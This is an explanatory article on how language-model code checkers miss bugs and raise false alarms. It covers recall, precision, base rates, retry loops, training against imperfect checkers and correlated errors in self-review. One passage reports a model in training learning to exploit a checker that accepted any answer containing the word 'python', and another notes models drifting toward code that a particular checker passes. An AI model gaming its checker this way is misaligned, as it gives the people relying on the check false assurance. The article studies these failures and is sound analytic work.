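# Missed Bugs and False Alarms When Language Models Check Code: Recall, Precision and Verification

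## What an automated code checker reports and how its errors are counted

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now used to check code as well as write it. They search programs for bugs, comment on proposed changes and sort older tools' warnings into real and false ones. They are used this way partly because of the volume of code to review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who spend more time reviewing code than writing it and still cannot keep up with what AI produces.

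A checker is an LLM, or a system built on one, that reads code and reports any bugs it finds. If it reports none, it has given a clean report. A checker errs when it misses a real bug or raises a false alarm by reporting a bug that does not exist.

### Bugs, changes and tools

A bug is a fault that makes a program behave differently from how its makers intended. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from LibTIFF, a library for reading image files. One of its functions divides without checking that the divisor is not zero, so an attacker might use a specially crafted image to crash the application that opens it.

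Software projects keep their code in a repository, which stores the files and their history. To change the code, a developer usually opens a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before anyone merges it. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) defines a pull request as a set of commits (saved edits), the combined difference they make to the code, and details such as a title, a description and an author. The review is a list of comments, each with a concrete fix.

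Static analysis examines code without running it. A static analyser traces how values could move through a program and warns where an error such as division by zero looks possible. A coding agent is an LLM that works in a loop, using tools to open files, search for names and run commands, and reading the output before the next step. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested mostly read and searched. The best of them, built on Claude Opus 5, executed code in fewer than a tenth of its turns.

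### Four jobs for a checker

The broadest task is to search a whole repository. The checker gets all the code, with no hint about where to look, and returns a list of findings. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) set this task on 20 open-source repositories, each frozen as it stood on 1 January 2025. Nobody knows every bug in a repository, so *PROBE* compared the findings with a reference set, which is a list of known bugs. Its reference set contained 2,457 bugs that were in the code on that date and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

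CRBugBench, a benchmark built by Yang and colleagues, tests the narrower task of reviewing a single change. The agent receives a pull request that introduced a bug, along with the repository as it stood before the change. The agent isn't told that there is a bug. It writes a list of findings, ranked by severity. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from open-source projects and 800 from one large company's private code.

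A third job is to accept or reject a program against its specification, the statement of what the program must do. This is the job closest to verification, which means deciding whether code may be accepted as free of the bugs that matter. The specification may be ordinary prose or formal. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list. Its pre-condition is that the list is not empty, and its post-condition is that the result is in the list and is at least as large as every other element. A weaker post-condition, requiring only that the result be in the list, would let through a program that returns the smallest number. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested a model on this job with prose specifications. The model received the specification, some visible tests and a candidate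 program that already passed those tests, and either blocked the program or let it through. A hidden test suite then determined whether the program was correct.

Finally, a checker can act as a filter, dismissing warnings from another tool. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 warnings that a static analyser had raised on advertising software at the Chinese company Tencent, and 328 of them were false.

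*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that dismissing a warning is a stronger claim than confirming one, because confirming a bug takes only one execution that triggers it, whereas a dismissal asserts that no execution can. It describes a bug in an Android audio driver that an earlier LLM-based filter and a manual review had both overlooked. The warning looks easy to dismiss because the code checks that a number is no greater than 16 just before using it as the limit for writing into an array of 16 slots. But the number is a 64-bit value that an attacker controls. A suitable negative value passes the check, becomes 17 when the program converts it to 32 bits, and causes a write past the end of the array.

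### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Whatever the job, each item that a checker judges ends up in one of four cells. "Positive" means that a bug is present.

| | Checker reports a bug | Checker reports no bug |
|---|---|---|
| **Bug present** | Found bug (true positive, TP) | Missed bug (false negative, FN) |
| **No bug present** | False alarm (false positive, FP) | Correct pass (true negative, TN) |

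For a filter, the items are the other tool's warnings. A missed bug is a correct warning that the filter dismissed, and a false alarm is an incorrect warning that it kept.

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real bugs that the checker reports.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported bugs that are real.
- False alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of correct code that the checker flags.
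- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low.

*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) follows the same convention, with vulnerable functions as the positive class.

A checker can reach full recall by flagging every program, so recall needs to be reported with the false alarm rate. Together, the two rates are the checker's operating point for a given model, prompt and decision rule. Dong always reports both. When the checker read each program eight times independently, it blocked 30.0% of the defective programs and 16.0% of the correct ones. A program counted as blocked if at least one reading blocked it, so the 30.0% is a union recall, the share of known bugs that at least one of several runs finds.

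A single score can hide false alarms or missed bugs. On a test set that is half vulnerable, flagging every function gives a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.5 and a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67, as *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) notes. Accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, can be high even when a checker misses every bug. If one function in a hundred is vulnerable, a checker that flags nothing is 99% accurate. On the Tencent warnings, an older detector called LineVul scored 76% accuracy by dismissing every warning, including all 105 real bugs. A test set can also fix a score in advance. The one in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) contains only vulnerable functions, so false alarms are impossible and precision is 1.0 whatever the model flags.

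Calculating a false alarm rate requires counting the correct items. This is possible for programs, functions and warnings, but a repository does not divide naturally into places without a bug, so whole-repository studies report recall and precision instead. Paina and colleagues count a finding as a hit only if it matches a bug in the reference set, so reporting a real bug that the maintainers never fixed lowers precision. For pull requests, Yang and colleagues use recall@k, the share of tasks in which the known bug appears among the checker's first k findings. Recall@5, for example, measures how often a developer who reads only the first five comments would see the known bug.

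People use "false positive rate" for two different fractions. In statistics it is the false alarm rate defined above, the share of correct code that is flagged. Du and colleagues use it for the share of warnings that are false, 328 out of 433 or 76%, which is one minus precision. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* also uses a share of warnings when it describes Google's 10% limit on false positives in code review. The limit applies to "effective" false positives, which are warnings after which the developer took no positive action, so a correct warning that the developer misunderstood counts against the tool. A tool within Google's limit has a precision of at least 90% by that standard, while a tool with a false alarm rate of 10% may have a far lower precision.

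### Precision depends on how common bugs are

Suppose a checker with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% checks 1,000 items. If half of them are buggy, it finds 400 of the 500 bugs and flags 50 of the 500 correct items. Of its 450 reports, 400 are real, so its precision is 89%. If only 2% of the items are buggy, it finds 16 of the 20 bugs but also flags 98 of the 980 correct items, so its precision is 16 in 114, or 14%. F1 also drops, from 0.84 to 0.24, even though the checker is as good at telling buggy code from correct code as it was before.

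In general, if p is the share of items that contain a bug, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

When bugs are rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Guo and colleagues suggest that a realistic rate for C code by experienced developers is one vulnerability in every 500 functions. At that rate, the same checker would have a precision of 1.6%. For even half of its reports to be real, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.16%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that watch computers for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate was the limiting factor in their performance. The base-rate fallacy is judging a detector without considering how rare its targets are, and *Dos and Don'ts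 of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) still lists it among the field's pitfalls.

Whoever builds a test set often chooses how common bugs are in it. Guo and colleagues list two datasets of functions from the same video software, FFmpeg. One has 4,981 vulnerable functions and 4,788 secure ones, while the other has 213 vulnerable and 5,550 secure. With the same recall and false alarm rate on both, the checker in the example would have a precision of 89% on the first and 23% on the second. They also list a dataset from the messaging program Pidgin with 297 secure functions for each vulnerable one, on which the checker's precision would be under 3%.

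Real detectors have lost more precision than the arithmetic predicts. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) reports that LineVul's precision fell by 85 percentage points in a more realistic setting. The rarity of vulnerable code cannot fully explain this, because the area under the curve fell too, by 33.6 points. That area measures how well a detector ranks vulnerable code above other code, and it does not depend on the proportions of the two.

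So a published precision depends on both the checker and the mix of buggy and correct code it was tested on. Recall and the false alarm rate apply better to new code, provided that its bugs are about as hard to spot and its correct code about as easy to clear. Readers can estimate precision from those two figures and a rough guess at how common bugs are, which varies a lot between jobs. About a quarter of the Tencent warnings were real, and the example checker would reach a precision of 72% as a filter on them, which is good enough to be useful. If it checked every function in a mature C project, where bugs are much rarer, it would raise more false alarms than its users could handle.

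### Words that change their meaning

Two habits in the literature can make a reader take a result for its opposite.

Some studies treat correct code as the positive class. This comes naturally to people who think of a checker as something that programs pass, but it swaps the names of the errors. In Jin and Chen (2026), *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, a "false negative" is a correct program that the model rejected. Prasetya and colleagues use the term the same way. If a model writes a post-condition that wrongly demands a non-negative result, the post-condition rejects −2 as the largest of −5, −2 and −10, and they count a false negative. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) also counts correct programs that a test suite fails as the suite's false negatives. Under these labels, "recall" is the share of correct code that the checker accepts, so a checker that accepts everything has perfect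 recall. *KernelAudit* (2026), on tools that validate AI-written code for graphics processors, uses plainer names, calling a faulty program accepted a "miss" and a correct one rejected a "false reject". Before using a false negative rate, a reader needs to know which class the study calls positive.

The word "conservative" is also used in two ways. A conservative model reports a bug only when it is confident, so it raises few false alarms but misses more bugs. In static analysis the word usually means the reverse. A conservative analyser assumes the worst about anything it cannot work out, so it reports too much. A University of Washington course slide, *Lackwit analysis*, defines the term as "may not return false negatives", under some conditions. *Mitigating False Positive Static Analysis Warnings*, by Guo, Tan and colleagues, attributes the large number of false warnings to the tools'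 "conservative approximations".

That usage is based on the idea of soundness. An analysis is sound for a stated class of bugs if it misses none of them. It achieves this by over-approximation, which means covering everything the program could do plus some things it never does. The extra behaviours show up as false alarms. An LLM's clean report doesn't guarantee that the code is free of any class of bug, and most static analysers in everyday use don't fully provide that guarantee either. According to *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by program-analysis researchers, all the realistic whole-program tools its writers knew of deliberately ignore some language feature that is hard to analyse, such as the JavaScript function that runs text as code.

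## How much a report of no bugs can be trusted

A clean report from an LLM checker is evidence that code is correct, but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on the checker's recall and slightly on its false alarm rate. Calculating it from these rates assumes that the checker spots this author's bugs as well as it spotted the bugs in its test set, which is often untrue.

### One failing run against every possible run

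One failing execution proves a bug, but a clean report, like the dismissal of a warning, is a claim about every input, and often about every order of events and every state of the machine. A small function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion a second would need almost 600 years to try them all, so testers try a sample. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, use unit tests as the standard of correctness in their experiments, but note that a finite set of tests does not establish correctness on every input. A mathematical proof can cover all inputs, but only for the property that somebody wrote down.

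A checker's false alarms are easier to find than its missed bugs. A reported bug points to a place in the code and often to a way of triggering the fault, so a developer can write a test and see whether it fails. If the report was a false alarm, the developer has only lost some time. When the checker misses a bug, its report gives the developer nothing specific to test, so anyone who doubts a clean report has to review the code again from the start.

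*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, a method that relies on reported errors being checkable. The first stage proposes errors in a solution, and the second validates each one, using 16 votes per proposed error in one experiment. More votes make the verdict on a proposed error more accurate, but they can't recover an error that the first stage missed.

Organisations therefore tend to learn much more about their tools' false alarms than about the bugs those tools miss. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, but only 22% said their organisation tracks escaped defects, the bugs that reach production.

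An empty list of findings can also mean that the checker never finished. In the experiments for *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 14 review sessions crashed, timed out or returned output that the software could not parse. The researchers first scored these as reviews with no findings and later excluded them. An automated pipeline that makes the same mistake will report the code as clean whenever the checker crashes, so it needs to record whether the checker finished.

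### The odds after a clean report

Suppose that a share p of a team's changes are buggy, and that the checker has recall r and false alarm rate f. Buggy changes that pass make up p(1 − r) of the total, and correct changes that pass make up (1 − p)(1 − f). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a passed change is buggy:

odds after a clean report = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / (1 − f).

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the prior odds, the odds of a bug before the check. A clean report multiplies these odds by (1 − r) / (1 − f). If this second fraction is 1, the report carries no information, and the closer it is to 0, the more reassuring the report is.

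Take 1,000 changes, of which 200 are buggy, so that the prior odds are 1 to 4. Four operating points give these results:

| Recall | False alarm rate | Precision | Buggy changes that pass | Correct changes that pass | Buggy share of passed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 10% | 64% | 56 | 720 | 7% |
| 72% | 40% | 31% | 56 | 480 | 10% |
| 30% | 10% | 43% | 140 | 720 | 16% |
| 30% | 1% | 88% | 140 | 792 | 15% |

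Precision does not appear in the formula, and on its own it is a poor guide to the last column. The checker with 88% precision would look best to anyone reading its bug reports, but 15% of the code it passes is buggy. A smaller share of the code passed by the checker with 31% precision is buggy, even though more than two thirds of its bug reports are false alarms.

The false alarm rate has some effect on the buggy share of the changes that pass, because each false alarm removes a correct change and leaves the missed bugs. At 72% recall, raising the false alarm rate from 10% to 40% raises the buggy share from 7% to about 10%. This effect disappears if people investigate the reports, clear the false alarms and fix the 144 bugs that the checker found. All 1,000 changes then ship, and 56 of them are buggy, whatever the false alarm rate was.

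In practice, a clean report can be very weak evidence that a program has no bugs. Dong measured 30.0% recall and a 16.0% false alarm rate. At those rates, a clean report multiplies the odds of a bug by 0.70 / 0.84, or 0.83, so a program with a 20% chance of being buggy beforehand still has a 17% chance after passing. The visible tests had presumably already removed the easiest bugs, but many teams also run their checkers after such tests. If 20% of changes are buggy, a checker with a 10% false alarm rate would need a recall of about 96% for only 1% of the changes it passes to be buggy.

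The share of passed changes that contain bugs can be low even when the checker is poor. If 2% of all changes are buggy, a checker with 30% recall and a 10% false alarm rate reduces the share among passed changes only to about 1.6%, compared with 2% if every change were passed.

### Rewriting code until it passes

Coding agents often work in a loop, where a model writes a program and tries again until a checker reports no bugs. Suppose 10% of the candidate programs are correct, and the checker has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. In each round, 9% of candidates are correct and pass, 18% are wrong and pass, and 73% are rejected. Two thirds of the accepted programs are therefore wrong. The clean-report formula gives the same answer, since prior odds of 9 to 1 that a program is wrong, multiplied by 0.2 / 0.9, come to 2 to 1.

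Allowing more attempts does not change this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact result for independent attempts. If a is the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all, then the chance of ending with a correct program after at most N attempts is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As the number of attempts N grows, the chance that at least one program passes climbs towards 1, and the chance that the loop delivers a correct program climbs towards a / s. In the example, that limit is 0.09 / 0.27, or one third. With one attempt, the loop delivers a correct program 9% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time. With ten attempts, the figures are 32% and 64%.

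A false alarm does less damage than a missed bug. It rejects a correct program, so the model has to write another, and the main harm is the extra attempt. The retry also gives wrong programs another chance to be accepted, but this effect is modest. Raising the false alarm rate from 10% to 40% increases the wrong share of accepted programs from 67% to 75%, whereas raising recall from 80% to 98% cuts it from 67% to 17%. If retries take little time and compute, even a checker that rejects half of all correct programs can be a good choice. With 98% recall, it would leave 26% of accepted programs wrong and need about 15 attempts on average, compared with about 4 for the checker with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate.

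Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on an earlier generation of models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had each model write at least 200 programs for every task in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. They checked the programs with the benchmark's own tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find which of the accepted programs were correct. The accepted programs that were wrong are missed bugs, which they call "false positives", and these made up a larger share of the accepted programs for weaker models. In many cases, even unlimited retries would not have let a weaker model match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

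Stroebl and colleagues then scored the models so that a correct program earned 1 point and an accepted wrong one lost 4. The best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even when computing time was not counted. With a large enough penalty, the best limit was zero. More attempts lower the score because models solve the easy tasks early, and nearly every candidate for the remaining tasks is wrong. With the checker in the example, 18% of accepted programs are wrong on a task where half the candidates are correct, and 96% are wrong on a task where one in a hundred is correct. So a program that passes on the twentieth attempt deserves less trust than one that passes on the first.

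False alarms do little harm only if rejected fixes can be retried. Iyengar studied an LLM that judges proposed fixes for 492 real issues in open-source projects. With one attempt per issue, submitting only the fixes that the LLM approved lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the LLM rejected correct fixes and nothing replaced them. That score treats a wrong fix and no fix as equally bad, so a team that would much rather have no fix than a wrong one might still want the filter.

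Iyengar's formula also assumes that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. A model that sees the checker's feedback will do better than the formula predicts if it fixes real bugs, and worse if it shifts towards code that this particular checker accepts. The pass rate rises in both cases, so a rise doesn't show which one happened.

### Training against an imperfect checker

Researchers have studied that drift most closely in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several programs for a task, a checker scores them, and the training algorithm makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The checker rewards wrong code when it misses a bug and withholds a reward from correct code when it raises a false alarm.

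Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a small model on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly corrupting the checker's verdicts. Their theory predicts that the model improves if recall minus the false alarm rate, known as Youden's index, is positive, and gets worse if it is negative. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try. This rose to 20.8% after training with a perfect checker and to 13.4% with an index of 0, but fell to 0.16% with an index of −0.1.

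Rad and colleagues also compared two checkers with the same index of 0.3. One caught every wrong program but rejected 70% of the correct ones. The other, an extreme case of a conservative checker, never rejected a correct program but caught only 30% of the wrong ones. The model trained with the first checker reached 16.0%, against 14.6% with the conservative one. The gap is small and comes from five runs of each, but it suggests that missed bugs do more harm in training than false alarms at the same rate.

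Models can train well despite a good deal of random error in the verdicts. Plesner and colleagues reversed all the verdicts on a group of attempts 20% of the time, and the resulting model scored within one percentage point of a model trained on correct verdicts, though the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. But they drew new errors each time a task came up in training, whereas a real checker with a blind spot tends to miss the same bug every time. In a separate experiment, they replaced the tests with an LLM that predicted whether each test would pass. The best validation score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges differed in several ways, so we can't tell which kind of error lowered the scores.

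*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested what happens when the same bugs are missed repeatedly. One set of models trained on 250 Python tasks with about three original tests each, and another trained on the same tasks with roughly a hundred tests each. The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points below the others. The untrained model already produced the same wrong programs, and they did not become more common over 400 training steps. This is reassuring about a mild case, with short tasks and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

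The same experiment included an audit of all 2,821 supposedly wrong programs that the weak tests had rewarded in one family of models. Only about 48% had real bugs, by a weighted count. Many of the others had failed the stronger tests because those tests were faulty. Stroebl and colleagues treated every failure on such tests as a bug, so their figures for wrong programs may be too high.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that how often a checker errs matters less than whether a model can learn to trigger its misses. It describes an experiment with arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

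An average error rate does little to predict such a collapse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a checker that accepted a range of wrong numbers on both sides of the right answer. The researchers then halved the range by keeping only one side. The new checker missed fewer errors at the start of training, but the models trained with it ended up worse, apparently because the one-sided range pushed them steadily towards overestimates or underestimates. Recall measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how far the checker's clean reports can be trusted afterwards.

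### Bugs that the author and the checker both overlook

The formula for the odds after a clean report treats recall as a fixed property of the checker, but recall also depends on the bugs. The formula should use recall on the bugs that this particular author leaves behind, which may be lower than the recall measured on another collection of bugs. It may be lower because a capable author has already avoided the easy bugs, or because the author and the checker are the same model, or similar ones, and make the same mistakes about the code.

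There is good evidence that stronger models leave bugs that are harder to catch. Iyengar measured how many wrong programs from each of 17 models passed HumanEval's original tests. The tests missed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, so their recall fell from 98.5% to 69%. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs made up a larger share of the accepted programs when the model was weak. The two findings are compatible because a weak model writes so few correct programs that even if only a small fraction of its wrong ones pass, they make up a large share of those accepted.

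Language models used as checkers show the same decline. Gupta and Joshi cite one whose recall, without an answer key, fell from 68% to 17% as the model whose work it checked got stronger. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 checking models with 15 models that wrote solutions to reasoning problems, offers an explanation. When a strong model makes an early mistake, the rest of its solution tends to be consistent with that mistake, so the result looks sound. Weak models are more likely to contradict themselves, which makes their mistakes easier to notice.

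Different models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a test question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models from Meta did so on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so on more than 99%. The overlap was greater between more accurate models. Using one company's model to write code and another's to review it therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

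For the same reason, a panel of reviewers adds less than the same number of independent reviewers would. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading LLM judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. In Iyengar's data, a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Majority voting helps if most judges can see the error, but otherwise makes the result worse. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of relying on one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut that share by a quarter.

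None of this shows that a model is especially bad at spotting its own bugs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* includes an exploratory test in which two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, had to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that had passed weak tests. The score was the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek scored 0.894 on programs by a small 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.617 on its own. MiMo scored 0.786 and 0.639. However, the two models did no better on each other's programs than on their own, and all four combinations of judge and author scored between 0.592 and 0.639. These results suggest that the bugs were simply hard for both models to spot, though they can't rule out that models are slightly worse at judging their own programs.

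*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more practical comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 competitive programming problems, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer could not run any code and had to return either the original draft or a corrected version.

| Author | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Problems solved before and after review |
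|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6%, 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6%, 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4%, 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4%, 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 repaired almost two thirds of its own failing drafts, which would be hard to explain if models couldn't find their own mistakes. Claude left only ten failing drafts, and each reviewer repaired three of them. Ten drafts are too few for a firm conclusion, and at least one of the repairs to GPT-5.5's drafts only removed stray formatting that had kept the evaluator from reading the program. Still, repair rates depended more on which model wrote the draft than on whether the same model reviewed it. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already done more checking while writing, which left less for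 any reviewer to find.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) is more pessimistic about self-review. It cites research in which a model reviewing its own work reverted to its original errors, and other research in which LLM-written tests concentrated on the kinds of mistake LLMs make and neglected the more varied mistakes of human programmers. A model that misreads a requirement may well write both a wrong program and a test that the wrong program passes. But the paper acknowledges that none of the research it cites directly measured the bugs that an author and a reviewer both miss when the reviewer has nothing else to go on.

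In the survey that Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and stands to gain if companies worry about agents reviewing their own code. Self-review is rarely the only safeguard, since 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. It is less clear how closely they read it, because 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail.

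A team in this position should measure recall on bugs in its own agents' code, because a figure from another test set could be far too high. Suppose a checker has a recall of 72% on a public test set but only 40% on the bugs in the agents' code. If 20% of changes are buggy and the false alarm rate is 10%, then 14% of the changes that pass are buggy, twice the 7% that the team would expect from the public figure.

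## Choosing between missed bugs and false alarms

When a checker finds a possible bug, it can report it and risk a false alarm, or leave it out and risk missing a real bug. The better choice depends on how likely the bug is and how much harm each error would do. If a missed bug would do far more harm than a wasted check, it is better to report even unlikely bugs. But companies that build checkers for human readers have often chosen to leave out uncertain bugs, because people stop reading a tool's reports when most of them are wrong.

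### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a suspected bug is real, C_miss the cost of missing a real bug, and C_alarm the cost of a false alarm. Reporting the suspicion costs (1 − p) × C_alarm on average, and leaving it out costs p × C_miss. Reporting is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_alarm,

which rearranges to

p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss).

Suppose a false alarm takes an engineer 15 minutes to check, at a cost of $25, and a bug that escapes into the product costs $5,000. The threshold is then 25 / 5,025, or about 0.5%. At that level, 200 reports contain 199 false alarms, which cost $4,975 to check, and one real bug, which would have cost $5,000.

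The amounts are only illustrative, and only their ratio matters. Keeping the $25 check and changing the cost of a miss moves the threshold a long way:

| Suspected fault | Cost if missed | Report if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a comment | $5 | 83% |
| Ordinary defect | $5,000 | 0.5% |
| Security hole | $500,000 | 0.005% |

Telling the model to report only what it is confident about would suit the typo but be far too strict for the other two faults.

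The threshold applies to the least certain report worth making. A checker with a 0.5% threshold also reports bugs it is nearly certain of, so its overall precision may be far higher than 0.5%. High overall precision doesn't show that the threshold is right, because a checker could raise its precision by dropping uncertain reports that were well worth $25 each.

C_miss also depends on what happens after the check. If later tests would catch four fifths of the missed defects at little cost, a miss costs about $1,000 on average and the threshold rises to 2.4%. The last check before release should therefore use a lower threshold than an early one.

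The rule needs a reasonable estimate of p, which a model's stated confidence may not provide. It also assumes that somebody checks every report with equal care. Checking 200 reports at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, and few engineers would still read carefully after a week in which nearly every report was wrong.

### OpenAI's case for precision

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex, its coding agent. They argue that precision matters more than recall for usability, because people bypass a safeguard that is slow or noisy. OpenAI therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for comments that developers would trust. Each comment should have a high expected value, which they write as

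P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

The first term is the harm avoided by catching a real bug. The second is the time the reader spends on each comment, correct or not. The third is any further harm from a false alarm, such as a needless change to working code.

Setting this value to zero gives another threshold:

p > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm).

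If verification costs $25, catching a bug saves $5,000 and a false alarm does no further damage, the threshold is again 0.5%, so the formula itself doesn't favour precision. For the threshold to reach 50%, a false alarm would have to do $4,950 of damage on top of the time spent checking it. A single wrong comment rarely does that much harm directly, so the figure is plausible only if it includes the cost of real bugs that developers later overlook because they have stopped reading the comments.

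Verification can also cost much more than $25. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) recalls thinking that comments on her own code were wrong, then realizing after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. If that hour cost $100, the threshold for a $5,000 bug would be 2%. She adds that even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments found it hard to judge code they did not maintain. Some comments counted as false alarms in published precision figures may therefore have identified real bugs.

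OpenAI's preference for precision is a default that users can change. Trębacz and colleagues shifted the same model from high precision to high recall by telling it to share as many findings as possible instead of reporting only critical and certain problems. A team can put such instructions in a file for a whole repository or for one package, so it can ask the model to report more possible bugs in its payment code than in a research notebook. Some improvements avoid the trade-off. When the model could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

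Developers use the reviewer's comments in deployment. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as the company's own. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for human-written pull requests. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on code from the same underlying model.

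None of these figures measures missed bugs. OpenAI also tested recall, but only on bugs that an earlier reviewing model had found and people had confirmed, so the test could not include bugs that both models overlook. Even on this test, recall was lower on Codex's code than on human code, and recall on Codex's code fell faster when the researchers cut the reviewer's computing budget. This gap is worrying even though people acted on the reviewer's comments at similar rates for both kinds of code, because a reviewer can make equally useful comments on two sets of code and still miss more bugs in one.

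Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. In her talk, Trębacz said people were already starting to rely on the reviewer in this way. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, though it gives no number. High precision may make over-reliance worse, because developers who find that a reviewer's comments are nearly always right may assume that its clean reports are too. The formula for the odds after a clean report shows that precision isn't evidence that clean reports are right.

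### Counting only the bugs that people fix

A correct bug report helps only if someone acts on it. The useful measure is therefore effective recall, which is recall multiplied by the share of correct reports that people act on. One checker might find 80% of the bugs but raise so many false alarms that people act on only 30% of its correct reports. Its effective recall is 80% × 30% = 24%. A checker that finds 50% of the bugs but raises fewer false alarms, so that people act on 90% of its correct reports, has an effective recall of 50% × 90% = 45%.

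These numbers are invented, and other numbers could favor either checker. The noisy checker would be the better choice if people acted on more than 56% of its correct reports. For a team using the quieter checker, raising recall from 50% to 60% is worthwhile if people still act on more than 75% of its correct reports. To choose between the checkers, a team needs to measure both recall and the share of correct reports that people act on.

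OpenAI's 52.7% covers incorrect comments as well as correct ones, so it isn't quite the second factor. If three quarters of the comments were correct and authors ignored the rest, they acted on about 70% of the correct ones.

Makers of static analysers met this problem long before LLMs. Coverity began selling one in 2002. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, an account of the business written in December 2009, reports that when more than about 30% of warnings were false positives, people ignored the tool and real bugs got lost. Users who distrusted it labelled any confusing warning as false, which lowered their trust further. If the first three or so warnings were wrong, users tended to dismiss the tool. Coverity aimed to keep false positives below 20% and, when forced to choose, usually preferred fewer false alarms to more bugs. For years it left out checks for concurrency errors, which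 arise when several tasks run at once. The tool could find these bugs fairly easily, but many users couldn't follow the explanations.

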